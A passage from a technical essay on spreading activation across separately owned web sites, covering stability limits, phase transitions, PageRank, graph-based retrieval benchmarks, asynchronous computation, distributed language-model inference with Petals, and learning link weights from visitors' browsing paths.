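If q is 0.8, the total can't exceed five times the starting activation, no matter how many sites there are or how they link. The university would have to reduce its factor from 2.1 to 0.8 or less, which would bring the loop gain down to 0.4 or less.

The cap is stricter than necessary. Activation also settles with factors of 0.5 and 1.9, even though 1.9 exceeds the cap. A site with many relevant links would have to split its allowance into small amounts. The argument also depends on every owner keeping to the cap and on messages arriving once and unaltered.

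A ceiling on each node's activation gives much weaker protection. It stops activation from growing without limit, but a loop with a gain above 1 can still push its nodes to the ceiling and hold them there. Akim, Dix and colleagues (2011), in *Spreading Activation for Web Scale Reasoning*, call these nodes "greedy" because they become active whatever the input. In one simulation, they reduced the starting activation from 1 to 0.001, and the greedy nodes still became highly active. When they used a function that weakened small signals, the activation of these nodes faded along with the input.

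The proportional cap is a problem for Goertzel's WebMind, where "attention" consists of pages and categories keeping each other active, because under the cap all activity dies away once the input stops. For a group of nodes to stay active without input, the gain has to reach at least 1 at some level of activity, and something else then has to limit it. Akim and colleagues note that brains work somewhat like this, since a slight movement at the corner of the eye can cause a moment of panic. But greedy nodes also appear in this kind of network, so a designer who wants lasting attention has to accept some risk of fixation.

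### The travelling agent's budget

Heylighen and Bollen's travelling agent has a form of the cap built in, because it divides its activation among its copies. Suppose that an agent starts with an activation of 1 and that a server makes a copy only if the copy's share would be at least 0.01. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 copies exist at once. Even a page with 10,000 links can't produce more than 100 copies, although the agent then needs some way to choose among the links.

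Dividing activation among copies limits how many copies there can be, but not how long they last. An agent that always found a single good link would keep all its activation, and if the links formed a loop, it could follow them forever.

Decay limits this. With d = 0.5, the copies' total activation is at most 0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two and about 0.016 after six. After seven steps it is at most 0.008, so no copy can be above the threshold. There are at most 50 copies after the first step, then 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1, for a total of at most 97 page visits.

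That's a tight limit for a search of the whole Web. With the same decay, lowering the threshold to 0.0001 would allow up to 5,000 copies at once instead of 50, but would extend the search only from six steps to 13. Lowering the threshold therefore adds much more breadth than depth. To reach distant pages, the agent's owner would need a decay factor closer to 1, and each copy would then use the servers' time for longer.

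### Abrupt changes

In *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1987), Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg predicted that a large network could switch suddenly from local to network-wide activity after a small change in its settings. They borrowed the idea from physics, where a slight change in temperature turns water into ice.

Luu (2017) explains the simplest form of their model in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*. Each active process sets off z others on average, each of those sets off z more, and so on. If z is below 1, the average number of processes involved is 1 + z + z² + … = 1/(1 − z). This is 2 if z is 0.5, 10 if z is 0.9 and 100 if z is 0.99. If z is 1 or more, the average is infinite. Raising z from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore increases the average only from 2 to 2.5, whereas raising it from 0.95 to 1.05 increases the average from 20 to infinity.

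For spreading activation, Huberman and Hogg used a model with three quantities. One is the average number of links per node, μ. The relaxation rate γ is the share of its activation that a node loses at each step, and α is the amount that it passes on to its neighbours, relative to its own activation. Shrager, Hogg and Huberman (1987), in *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*, write the model as

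A(N) = C(N) + (1 − γ)A(N − 1) + αRA(N − 1).

A(N) is the list of activations at step N, and C(N) is the input from outside. R is a table of weights that divides what each node passes on among its neighbours, with each node's shares adding up to 1. At each step, a linked node keeps 1 − γ times its activation and passes α times that activation to its neighbours, so total activation grows if α is larger than γ.

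This is closely related to the rule at the start of the section. If the input is constant and the activations have stopped changing, the equation becomes A = C/γ + (α/γ)RA, where α/γ replaces the decay factor d and the table R replaces Wᵀ. Since the weights in R only divide up existing activation, the limit is α/γ = 1.

The model predicts three kinds of behaviour:

- If α/γ is below 1, the activity settles down and stays near its source.
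- If α/γ is above 1 but nodes have fewer than one link on average, the activity keeps growing but can't leave a small cluster around the source.
- If α/γ is above 1 and nodes have more than one link on average, the activity keeps growing and spreads through much of the network.

The boundary at an average of one link per node comes from how the network is connected. With fewer links, a random network consists of many small pieces. Once the average passes 1, one large connected piece forms quite suddenly.

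Shrager and colleagues tested these predictions on random networks of 100 nodes with a single constant source. In each of their four experiments, they ran 25 trials at every setting and stopped a trial when the total activity settled or reached a set bound. In one experiment, they kept α/γ at 1.5 and raised the number of links from 20 to 100. The share of active nodes rose gradually, as they had expected for such a small network, but results varied most between trials at about 50 links. Because each link joins two nodes, 50 links give the 100 nodes an average of one link each, which is where the theory puts the boundary.

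The other experiments raised α/γ from two-thirds to 1.5, once with 20 links and once with 70. When the ratio was below 1, activity always settled. At about 1, activity rose sharply and trials took longest to finish, just as the loop with a gain of 0.95 was slow to settle.

The experiments confirm the mathematics for small random networks. They can't establish a safe number of links for the Web, because Web links are far from random and some pages have enormous numbers of them. Most pages also have well over one link, so the Web is already connected enough for activity to spread widely. Decay would have to keep activation local, and the owner of each independent site would choose their own decay rate.

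### Personalised PageRank

PageRank, the method with which Google originally ranked Web pages, is a close relative of spreading activation. It imagines a surfer who mostly follows links at random but sometimes jumps to a page anywhere on the Web. A page's score is the share of time that the surfer spends there. In the personalised version, the surfer always jumps back to one of the pages where the search started, so pages near these score higher. With d as the probability of following a link, the equation is

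x = (1 − d)s + dPᵀx.

The rule is the same, except that the starting values in s now add up to 1, and P is a table of link weights, with each node's outgoing weights also adding up to 1.

The outgoing weights in the pet example already add up to 1 for every node that has links. If "pet" and "disease" each start at 0.5, personalised PageRank with d = 0.5 gives 0.15 for the veterinary page, 0.075 for "animal" and about 0.06 for the human-health page. These are the earlier results divided by four, so the order is the same. (They assume that the surfer's walk ends at a page without links. Sending the surfer back to the start would raise all the scores in proportion.)

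Personalised PageRank can't run away, because a node never passes on more than d times its activation. Akim and colleagues call PageRank the "conservative" form of spreading activation because the total activation stays the same. The disadvantage is that a node with many links passes very little along each one. Other forms of spreading activation can pass a strong signal to several neighbours at once.

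Pavlović, Krész and Hajdu (2025), in *Leveraging Spreading Activation for Improved Document Retrieval in Knowledge-Graph-Based RAG Systems*, give an example where this makes a difference. Someone asks for the capital of the county that borders the county where Erik Jensen was born. To answer, a program needs information on five people and places, the last of which is Green Bay, Wisconsin. When each method could return ten entries, personalised PageRank left out Green Bay, while their version of spreading activation included all five. Green Bay only just made the list, in tenth place, and eight of the nine entries above it were tied at the maximum score of 1, including several that weren't needed to answer the question. They chose the example to illustrate their method and set its weights by hand, and they acknowledge that the method tends to bring in irrelevant entries.

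### Spreading activation in language-model retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has revived interest in the procedure. A RAG system searches for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The search usually picks the passages whose wording or meaning is closest to the question. This often fails on questions like the one about Erik Jensen, where the necessary documents have little in common with the question and the system has to get from one to the next.

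Several systems therefore build a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other things linked by their relations, and search along those links. HippoRAG, one of the best known, is modelled on human long-term memory and uses personalised PageRank. Researchers who compare spreading activation with HippoRAG are largely comparing two versions of the same idea.

In *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs*, Glybovets and Makarov (2026) multiply the activation that reaches a node at each step by the similarity between the node's description and the question, so unrelated nodes receive almost nothing. They also stop after three steps and ignore activation below 0.01. To prevent loops from reinforcing themselves, they let activation flow only from more active nodes to less active ones.

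The table shows their results on 1,000 questions from each of two test sets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, and exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the correct one.

| Method | MuSiQue: F1 | MuSiQue: exact match | 2Wiki: F1 | 2Wiki: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG | 39.4 | 17.6 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
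| LightRAG | 1.4 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| HippoRAG | 38.3 | 27.6 | 70.3 | 61.2 |
| QAFD-RAG | 48.0 | 33.5 | 69.4 | 59.5 |
| Spreading activation with the check | 41.7 | 32.8 | 55.0 | 47.8 |
| Spreading activation without the check | 34.3 | 26.1 | 51.4 | 44.3 |

Spreading activation did slightly better than HippoRAG on MuSiQue and much worse on 2Wiki. Glybovets and Makarov attribute the poor result partly to their graph, which has no separate nodes for dates or nationalities, though many 2Wiki answers are one or the other. The comparison is also unfair, because they took the figures for the first four methods from an earlier paper that used a different language model and perhaps different questions. LightRAG's scores are so low that something probably went wrong in that test.

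The last two rows are much better evidence, because only the check differs between them. The check raised F1 by 7.4 points on MuSiQue and 3.6 on 2Wiki, and made the search 1.5 to 4.9 times faster. Without it, the number of active nodes grew roughly geometrically until they covered a large part of the graph. Huberman and Hogg's theory would predict this, because the MuSiQue graph has 55,823 nodes and 76,107 relations, or about 2.7 links per node, well above the boundary of one.

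The decay factor mattered little. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 (no decay) changed F1 by at most 4 points, about the margin of error, probably because the other restrictions already kept the activation under control. The number of steps mattered far more. A single step did worse than an ordinary search without a graph, and a second step added 12.7 points on MuSiQue and 18.8 on 2Wiki. Further steps added little or nothing, and a fourth more than doubled the search time.

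Pavlović and colleagues used smaller language models and 100 questions from each test set, and checked the answers by hand. With the model phi4, their system answered 67 of the MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 46 for an ordinary RAG search and 70 for HippoRAG 2, a later version of HippoRAG. On 2Wiki, their system and HippoRAG 2 each answered 76 correctly. With another model, gemma3, their system answered 56 correctly on MuSiQue and 66 on 2Wiki, compared with 59 and 75 for HippoRAG 2.

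Their best results came from letting the language model reason in steps and search again after each one. With phi4, this brought the scores to 75 and 87. The reported comparison didn't run HippoRAG 2 this way, so part of the advantage may come from the repeated searches. Pavlović and colleagues also chose some settings separately for each test set, picking whichever gave the best results, which tends to make a method look better than it is. On this evidence, spreading activation is a good way to search a graph, about as good as personalised PageRank.

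To keep the activation from spreading too far, they lowered every link weight w to (w − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) before each search, so a weight of 0.7 became 0.5 and a weight of 0.4 became 0. Otherwise almost every node could become strongly active, and the language model would receive far too much text.

In both studies, one owner held the whole graph. Glybovets and Makarov kept their graph in a single database on a laptop, and Pavlović and colleagues built theirs from one collection of documents. *KG-Infused RAG* (2025) describes a system that spreads activation over existing graphs such as Wikidata and uses the facts it finds to improve a search of a separate text collection. Wikidata is also a single database with one host, although many thousands of volunteers write it.

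Akim and colleagues came closer to a network with many owners. Their program spread activation among the items in its own memory. When an item became active enough, the program fetched related data from the Web and spread activation to the new items too. The data could come from many organisations, but one program did all the arithmetic. On a BBC data set of 20 million statements, changing the threshold for fetching had little effect on the most active items.

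In their tests, some items oddly became more active when the program fetched less data. The program divided a node's activation by the number of its links, but it could count only the links it had already loaded. If a category has 1,000 members, each should receive a thousandth of what the category passes on, but if the program has loaded only two of them, each receives half. This happened only with extreme settings, but a site with access to its own links and few of its neighbours' would routinely make this kind of mistake.

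## Running the computation on machines with different owners

In the calculations so far, all nodes update in step. On a single computer this is easy, because the program finishes one pass before it starts the next. Independent sites have no common clock, and no common operator to tell them when a pass begins or notice that one of them has stopped. Each site has to work with the messages it has received, some of which will be late, repeated or out of order.

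### Messages that arrive twice

In the pet example, the veterinary page has an activation of 0.45 until a message from "animal" adds 0.15. Suppose "animal" is on the clinic's server and the page is on the university's. The clinic's server sends the instruction "add 0.15", and the university's server carries it out and sends a confirmation, which gets lost. The clinic's server can't tell this apart from a lost instruction, so it sends the instruction again. The page ends up with an activation of 0.75 instead of 0.60.

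The clinic could avoid this by sending its latest total, in this case "the contribution from 'animal' is now 0.15". The university stores one total for each incoming link and overwrites it when a new total arrives, so a repeated message does no harm. A lost message does little harm if the clinic resends its total from time to time.

Totals take more memory than increments, and they need serial numbers so that an old total that arrives late doesn't replace a newer one. Increments can arrive in any order, but each has to arrive exactly once.

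### Working with old values

Even with careful bookkeeping, every site works with numbers that are slightly out of date. In 1969, Chazan and Miranker analysed calculations in which each machine recomputes its own part whenever it is ready, using the last values it received from the others. They called this "chaotic relaxation", now usually called asynchronous iteration.

*Asynchronous parareal time discretization for partial differential equations* (2021) gives their condition for reaching the right answer as

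ρ(|M|) < 1.

M is the table of factors that one pass applies (dWᵀ in the activation rule), |M| is the same table with any minus signs removed, and ρ is the spectral radius. Machines that work in step need only ρ(M) < 1.

If all the link weights are positive, the two conditions are the same. A network of relevance scores that settles when its sites work in step will therefore also settle on the same answer when they use old values. Sites that keep to the proportional cap meet the condition automatically.

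For example, in the loop with a gain of 0.95, each trip removes 5 per cent of the remaining error, whether it takes a second or a day. The clinic's total still gets close to 20, but delays affect how soon.

The guarantee is weaker if some links reduce activation. Suppose that nodes A and B each keep 0.6 of their activation at every pass, A adds 0.6 of its activation to B, and B subtracts 0.6 of its activation from A. If both nodes update at the same time, each pass multiplies the activation by about 0.85 in the long run, so it dies away. But the factor would be 1.2 if the minus sign were ignored, and because this is above 1, some pattern of delays will keep the activation of the original two nodes from ever settling. A designer who adds negative links to limit over-active nodes could run into this problem.

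The sites also have to keep taking part, because no part of the calculation may be abandoned permanently (*On Parallel or Distributed Asynchronous Iterations with Unbounded Delays*, 2022). Chazan and Miranker's model puts an upper limit on delays, as does *Fault Tolerance of Accelerated Asynchronous Fixed-Point Iterations on Flexible Computing Infrastructure* (2026). More general models allow delays of any length, as long as old values eventually stop being used. These models suit independent sites better, because nobody can promise that someone else's server will reply within a fixed time.

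Knowing when to stop the computation is also hard. A site whose values have stopped changing may have finished or may be waiting for a slow message. *Asynchronous iterative computations with Web information retrieval structures*, which applies the method to PageRank, uses a "persistence counter" that must reach a set value before a machine reports that it has converged. Some program still has to collect these reports and end the run.

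### PageRank without a central computer

*Distributed Pagerank for P2P Systems* (Sankaralingam, Sethumadhavan and Browne, 2003) applied asynchronous iteration to a peer-to-peer network, in which users' own computers hold the documents. Each computer stores its documents' ranks and outgoing links, and the addresses of the computers that hold the linked documents. When a document's rank changes by more than a set proportion, the computer sends an update along each of the document's links. Each update is 24 bytes, 16 to identify the document and 8 for the value. Smaller changes produce no messages, so the traffic dies down by itself.

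They simulated 500 computers and up to 5 million documents, and compared the ranks with those from an ordinary central calculation. For the largest collection, with a threshold of 0.2 (a change of 20 per cent), the network sent 169 million messages. The average rank was off by about 2 per cent, but the worst was off by 135 per cent. With a threshold of 0.001, it sent 440 million messages and no rank was off by more than 0.07 per cent.

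At 24 bytes each, 440 million messages total less than 11 gigabytes. Sankaralingam and colleagues estimated that the calculation would take 88 hours at 32 kilobytes per second. That is roughly how long one connection would need to carry all the traffic, so 500 computers sending at the same time should finish much sooner.

The method worked well even when some computers were absent. For every document in the largest collection to pass a strict test, it needed 120 passes when all the computers were present, 141 when a random quarter were missing at any time, and 241 when half were. With all the computers present, more than 99 per cent of documents were within 1 per cent of the correct rank in fewer than ten passes.

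In the simulation, all the available computers started each pass together and messages arrived instantly, which wouldn't happen on the Internet. It therefore tested the effect of absent computers but barely tested the effect of out-of-date values. The scheme also handles new and deleted documents incrementally. A new document sends its contribution along its links, and a deleted one sends the same amount with a minus sign. At a threshold of 0.001, one new document among 5 million led to updates for only about 6,000 others. But a duplicate message would leave a lasting error, and a computer that disappears permanently can't send the negative amounts needed to remove its documents' contributions.

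### Slow, vanished and dishonest sites

A slow site delays the answer but doesn't change it, as long as the other sites wait. If the message from "animal" is late, the veterinary page temporarily has a value of 0.45 but still ranks first, ahead of the human-health page at 0.25. A search can therefore set a deadline, as Humphrys's selection server does, and use the last value it has from each site, though the ranking will be wrong if a missing message would have changed the order.

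A vanished site is worse, because other servers keep its last total. The calculation still settles, since a frozen value acts like an extra starting activation, but the answer then depends partly on pages that no longer exist. The usual defence is to give each contribution an expiry time. For example, the university could drop the contribution from "animal" unless the clinic renews it within a day. A short expiry time removes dead sites quickly but also drops slow ones, and nobody outside can tell whether a site is dead or slow until it replies.

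In Sankaralingam and colleagues' scheme, the sender keeps undelivered updates and resends them until they arrive. This works if an owner switches a computer off overnight, but if the computer never comes back, the sender needs a rule for giving up. Neither resending nor giving up recovers the documents on the lost computer, so another site must already hold a copy.

False values are the hardest problem, because the network settles on a wrong answer just as reliably as on a right one. Suppose a third owner's site holds the node "disease", which should pass 0.25 to the veterinary page and 0.25 to the human-health page. The owner sends the whole 0.50 to the human-health page instead. The human-health page now has 0.50 and the veterinary page only 0.35, which reverses their order, even though the site sent out no more activation than before and stayed within the cap.

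This owner may not have lied. Owners choose their own link weights, and this one may sincerely think that "disease" has nothing to do with animals. A checker can detect a site that applies different weights from the ones it publishes, but it can't use arithmetic to show that the published weights are fair.

Where several sites hold the same data, the searcher can ask three of them and take the middle value. A single false reply then can't move the result outside the range of the two honest ones. This fails if one owner runs two of the three sites under false identities, and it can't be used for data that only one site holds. For such data, the searcher can limit how much any one site contributes to a result. This reduces the damage from a dishonest site, but also the influence of a site that knows more than the others.

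### How often independent sites are available

The best long-run measurements come from SPARQL endpoints. SPARQL is the standard language for querying databases of linked facts, and an endpoint is a Web address that accepts such queries from anyone's program. Universities, companies and public bodies have run hundreds of endpoints, usually for free, so these endpoints are a fair test of how separately owned databases behave.

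Buil-Aranda, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *SPARQL Web-Querying Infrastructure*, monitored the public SPARQL endpoints in a well-known catalogue every hour for 27 months, by the end of which it listed 427. Average availability fell from 83 per cent in February 2011 to 51 per cent in April 2013. Most endpoints were either very reliable or almost always down. About 32 per cent were up at least 99 per cent of the time in an average month, while 24 per cent never answered during the study. The average fell partly because abandoned services stayed in the catalogue. DBpedia, a popular database of facts from Wikipedia, averaged 96 per cent availability.

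Response times were just as uneven. When Buil-Aranda and colleagues sent comparable queries combining several facts to all the endpoints, the slowest tenth accounted for 45 per cent of the total time. A program that needs an answer from every site will spend much of its time waiting for a few of them.

They also point out that if a question needs several endpoints at once, the endpoints' availabilities multiply. Ten sites that are each up 99 per cent of the time are all up at once about 90 per cent of the time. If each is up 95 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 60 per cent. Spreading activation can do better because it gives a usable answer even with some sites missing.

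The multiplication assumes that sites fail independently, which they often don't. Sites with different owners may depend on the same supplier. The endpoints for BBC Music, BBC Programmes and MusicBrainz all closed permanently when Talis, the company that hosted them, discontinued the service.

Availability doesn't seem to have improved since. *Eat your own KR* (2025) describes an index of 870 endpoints, only about 300 of which were available at any given time. The two studies compiled their lists differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

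More recently, sites that are online have started to turn programs away. *Did AI Crawlers Kill SPARQL Federation?* (2026) reports on a query engine that splits a question into many small queries for different endpoints. Three of its example questions used to work but now fail in under a second, after 30, 34 and 116 requests, because the endpoints limit how many requests they accept. The paper's suspected cause is heavy traffic from programs that collect text for AI companies, but the sites' owners had not confirmed this, and three questions are a small sample.

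Whatever their cause, these limits are a problem for the 1996 designs, which would send many small messages between sites. To stay within them, a site would have to send its updates in batches, so the other sites would work with older values. Asynchronous iteration allows this, but the user would wait longer.

### A language model on volunteers' machines

Volunteers have run a neural network across machines with many owners. A large language model consists of many layers in sequence, each of which turns one list of numbers (activations) into another. If the model is too big for one graphics processor, several machines can each hold a few consecutive layers and pass the activations to the next machine. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token requires a pass through all the layers.

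Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues built a system of this kind, called Petals, and described it in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023). They ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 servers in homes and university laboratories in Europe and North America. It produced 0.83 tokens per second, so a reply of 130 tokens, or about 100 words, would take more than two and a half minutes. Three powerful processors in a single machine produced 2.46 tokens per second. For people without such a machine, the fairest comparison is one processor that repeatedly loads parts of the model from ordinary memory, which produced about 0.05 tokens per second in practice and could produce at most 0.18 in theory.

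The delay on each connection affected speed more than its capacity did. In a test with ten servers and ten simultaneous users, cutting the capacity by 90% reduced each user's speed only from 1.17 to 1.05 tokens per second. Then raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 reduced the speed to 0.34 tokens per second.

Petals handles server disconnections well. Each server stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, and these are lost if it disconnects. The user's program therefore keeps a copy of the inputs to each group of layers. If a server fails, the program finds another with the same layers and sends it those inputs, so the new server can recompute the lost results.

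Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a smaller model on one computer, making transfers between groups of layers fail at random. For texts of 1,024 tokens, one failure per thousand transfers slowed Petals from 10.7 to 7.76 tokens per second. A system that restarted from the beginning after each failure slowed from 15.5 to 0.48 tokens per second. At one failure per hundred transfers, Petals ran at 2.17 tokens per second, while the other system did not finish within an hour.

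Servers also publish which layers they hold, and switch to different layers if some are left without a server. In a simulation with 206 servers that joined and left over time, total capacity was mostly within 10 to 15 per cent of the best possible.

Petals has much weaker protection against dishonest owners. Servers holding the first layers may be able to reconstruct the user's text from the activations they receive, so Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or set up a private network. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes dividing the model between the user's trusted device and a single untrusted server. This may well protect privacy better, but it doesn't use a pool of volunteers' machines.

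A server could also return false activations, perhaps to influence someone's answer or to earn a reward without doing the work. Borzunov and colleagues propose checkers that would send test requests disguised as ordinary ones and ban any server that fails. Users could also run the same request through two separate chains of servers and compare the results, which would take about twice as much computation. Test requests would eventually catch a server that kept returning false results, but one that falsified only a few replies could go unnoticed for a long time.

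Later systems have focused on speed. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the company Gradient, tested models with up to tens of billions of parameters on volunteers' machines. Their program chooses a chain of machines for each request, using measurements of speed and delay that the machines update every second or two. They report that it produced on average 1.58 times as much output as earlier decentralised systems, and at most 3.6 times as much.

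In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) used Petals to run a model with 30 billion parameters on three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, with 32 requests at a time. Sending activations between the machines took 57 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent when the machines were in one data centre. Their system, BloomBee, compresses the activations and starts sending those for one group of requests while it computes the next group. They report up to 1.76 times the output of earlier systems, including Petals, and intend BloomBee mainly for jobs where nobody is waiting for the result, such as processing large sets of documents.

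Both systems gain speed partly by using fewer machines for each request. Tong and colleagues keep each copy of the model within one region and prefer the shortest possible chain, and BloomBee leaves out machines with slow connections. These choices are sensible but favour a small number of well-connected owners.

The activations in Petals have little in common with relevance scores, which are also called activations. A relevance score is a single number attached to an item, and anyone can understand what it means. BLOOM's activations are lists of 14,336 numbers for each token, and the individual numbers usually mean nothing to a person. Scores from different sites can be added in any order, and an incomplete total is still useful, but a language model's layers must run in a fixed order, so a missing layer stops the computation until a replacement is available. Repeated passes also correct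 old or mistaken relevance scores once the right values arrive, whereas a wrong token stays in a language model's text and affects the tokens that follow.

The owners also contribute different things. The clinic and the university each bring a store that nobody else has, whereas one Petals server can replace another that holds the same layers. The Petals volunteers supply hardware for a single published model, and the user's program keeps a record of the data passed between their machines. Petals shows that a calculation can run across many owners' machines, but these owners contribute no knowledge of their own.

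## How sites learn links and search each other's stores

Spreading activation needs weighted links, but ordinary hyperlinks have no weights. Entering weights by hand would be impractical for millions of pages with thousands of owners, so Heylighen and Bollen wanted the network to learn them from the routes visitors take. A site also has to find useful material that its own pages don't link to, so it needs some description of what other sites hold.

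### Learning from visitors' paths

*Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996) gives three rules for changing the weights. Suppose a visitor goes from page A to page B and then to page C.

- *Frequency* adds 1 to each link that the visitor used, A → B and B → C.
- *Transitivity* adds 0.5 to the shortcut A → C.
- *Symmetry* adds 0.3 to the reverse links, B → A and C → B.

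The frequency rule can only strengthen links that visitors can already see, so the other two rules add new ones. If many people go from the clinic's page on dog behaviour to a university page on animals, and from there to the page on glass surfaces, the transitivity rule adds a direct link from the clinic's page to the glass page. If many visitors then use that link and continue to a fourth page, the clinic's page gets a direct link to that page too, so a long path that many people follow can shrink to a single step.

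Symmetry and transitivity together can also connect two pages just because both link to the same third page. If A1 and A2 both link to B, repeated use of the link A2 → B creates the reverse link B → A2. Visitors who then go from A1 to B and on to A2 create a link from A1 to A2, although nobody has suggested that the two are related.

Some of these proposals are poor. For example, someone who goes from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese" strengthens a link from "cat" to "cheese". Bollen and Heylighen gave such links a smaller bonus and relied on visitors to ignore the bad ones, which then fall behind other links in strength. They admit that the values 0.5 and 0.3 are largely arbitrary.

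An early plan for the experiment, on Principia Cybernetica Web, had two further rules. One removed weak links, and the other occasionally added a random link so that the network wouldn't get stuck in one state. Bollen and Heylighen used neither rule in the experiment.

### The 150-word experiment

They tested the rules on a network of the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts. Each noun had its own page and a weighted link to every other noun. The weights started as random numbers below 0.1, according to Bollen and Heylighen's later paper, *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*. A visitor began at a random word and saw the ten words with the strongest links from it, strongest first. The visitor was asked to pick the most closely related word, which opened that word's page with a new list of ten. If none seemed suitable, a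 link at the bottom showed the next ten.

The instructions, preserved in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment*, were to choose clear, intuitive associations rather than private ones, and to stop when tired. After each choice, the program changed the weights and reordered the lists for the next visitor.

Bollen and Heylighen ran the experiment twice in 1995, for a few weeks each time, with volunteers from newsgroups and mailing lists. The first run used frequency and transitivity, and the second added symmetry. They estimated that over 600 people took part in each run, based on server logs that showed about ten choices per visit and on the assumption that most people came only once. But they report 4,600 requests for the first run, which by the same method would suggest only about 460 participants.

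The network learned quickly. The table shows the five strongest links from "mind" in the second run after different numbers of visitor choices across the whole network.

| Start | After 600 choices | After 2,400 choices | After 4,200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | thought | thought | thought |
| order | idea | idea | idea |
| figure | research | knowledge | knowledge |
| party | problem | development | view |
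| question | need | change | education |

The size of the bonuses explains much of this speed. No link started with a weight above 0.1, and a single choice added 1, which put the chosen link above every link that had not yet earned a bonus. Learning slows later because one more point makes little difference to a link that already has a hundred.

The rules that propose links also proved useful. At least six of the 20 strongest links at the end of the second run first gained weight through symmetry or transitivity, before visitors started to choose them. Bollen and Heylighen also found nine groups of closely linked words. One contained "authority", "control", "power" and "influence", and another contained "age", "century", "evening", "week" and similar words. The groups from the two runs overlapped by 76 per cent, and the link weights of the two final networks had a correlation of 0.58. That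 is fair agreement for networks with different random starts, different visitors and one different rule, though Bollen and Heylighen concede that two runs are too few to prove the outcome stable.

The researchers had no separate record of the participants' own associations, so they could not measure how well the network had captured them. They therefore wrote a program that browsed like a person but had known associations, and used it to train 20 new networks with 3,000 choices each. On average, the links in each network had a correlation of 0.82 with the program's associations and 0.79 with the links in the other networks.

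But the program's associations came from the networks in the original experiment. Bollen and Heylighen acknowledge this circularity and answer that any well-structured set of associations would have worked. They are partly right, since the test does show that the rules can recover a structure from browsing alone. However, the same rules had produced that structure, so it may have been unusually easy for them to recover.

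Psychologists measure word associations more directly, by giving people a word, asking for the first word that comes to mind and publishing the results as norms. Heylighen (2001), in *Mining Associative Meanings from the Web*, quotes one set in which "bird" makes up 48 per cent of the responses to "seagull", and "ocean" 4 per cent. Comparing the learned links with norms for the same 150 words would show whether the network had learned people's own associations or only the clicks that its lists encouraged.

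The word-guessing test came from a French television game in which a player guesses a word from a partner's clues, such as "vehicle" and "water" for "boat". Bollen and Heylighen tested the word-finding program described earlier, which answered "office" when given "building", "work" and "paper". Heylighen judged that, within the limits of its vocabulary, it played "about as well as a human player". He gives no scores for the program or for any person, and the published examples are all successes. The program also had an easier task than a contestant because it chose from a list of 150 words instead of a whole language.

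### When owners compete for links

The experiment ran on one server with one owner, and the volunteers had nothing to gain by cheating. Two weaknesses of the method are more serious on commercial sites, where visits are worth money.

One problem is that popular links tend to stay popular. People tend to choose from the top of a list, and in the experiment they asked for more words only about one time in four, so links near the top collected more bonuses and stayed there. Bollen and Heylighen expected this to distort the network but found little sign of it, probably because symmetry and transitivity kept adding competing links. They did find what they call an attractor effect. In the first run, almost all paths soon led into one group of closely linked words, and words outside it had too few visitors to develop good links. Adding symmetry reduced the problem because every strong link into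 the group then produced a weaker one back out.

Critics objected that a Web with such rules would promote the lowest common denominator. In *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web*, Heylighen replies that people who know nothing about physics don't browse pages on quantum mechanics, so those pages would learn their links mainly from competent visitors. The rules would also leave the links made by a page's author unchanged. This is a good answer for specialist subjects, but it is less convincing for dog health, where worried owners greatly outnumber vets. It also assumes that all visitors are real.

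The other weakness is that site owners can fake visits. Suppose the dog owner goes from the clinic's page to a university page and then to a pet shop's page. Transitivity should strengthen a link from the clinic to the shop, but the clinic's server has no record of the last step. Bollen and Heylighen proposed that the browser identify the visitor's two previous pages to the shop's server, which would pass this information on to the clinic's server. The clinic would then add a link to the shop based on data from the shop's own server, which the shop's owner could fake.

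If the strongest link on the clinic's page has a weight of 200 (the numbers here are invented), the shop can raise its own link to 200.5 by reporting 401 fake visitors. Once the link tops the list, it will attract real visitors, each of whom adds a full point, and the clinic will find it hard to tell how the link got there.

Bollen and Heylighen suggested withholding the bonus until the visitor has spent some time on the new page or followed a link from it. They meant this to filter out disappointing pages, but a program that fakes visits can easily wait and click. The clinic could do better by limiting how much weight the reports from any one site can add, and by letting old weight fade unless new visitors renew it. An owner with many sites could still get round the limit. The clinic could also count only the clicks it sees on its own pages, but then it would lose all transitivity across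 sites.

Heylighen also proposes calculating link weights without clicks, by counting the pages on which two words appear together. The weight from one word to another is the share of pages containing the first word that also contain the second. Using a search engine's counts, he got 0.066 from "penguin" to "ice" and 0.010 from "ice" to "penguin". The difference makes sense because most pages about ice have nothing to do with penguins. This method needs no reports from other servers, but the shop could manipulate the weights by publishing thousands of pages that mention its name beside "dog", much as website owners have set up networks of pages solely to raise another page's rank in search engines.

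### Describing a store and choosing whom to ask

Learned links lead only to places that visitors have already reached. To find anything else, a site has to search other sites' stores, which takes four steps: somebody describes each store, and the searching site chooses which stores to search, sends them the query, and merges the results.

A MindSite would start from simplified models of other sites. Goertzel suggested that each model could be the same kind of index that WebMind makes for a single page or a category of pages, so neighbouring sites would represent a whole site as one very large category. He compared this to the way people have a rough picture of someone else's mind that is good enough for their own purposes.

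A much simpler summary lists the number of documents in the store and how many of them contain each word. Suppose that a store has N documents, of which n₁ contain the first search word and n₂ the second. If the two words occur independently of each other, the expected number of documents with both is

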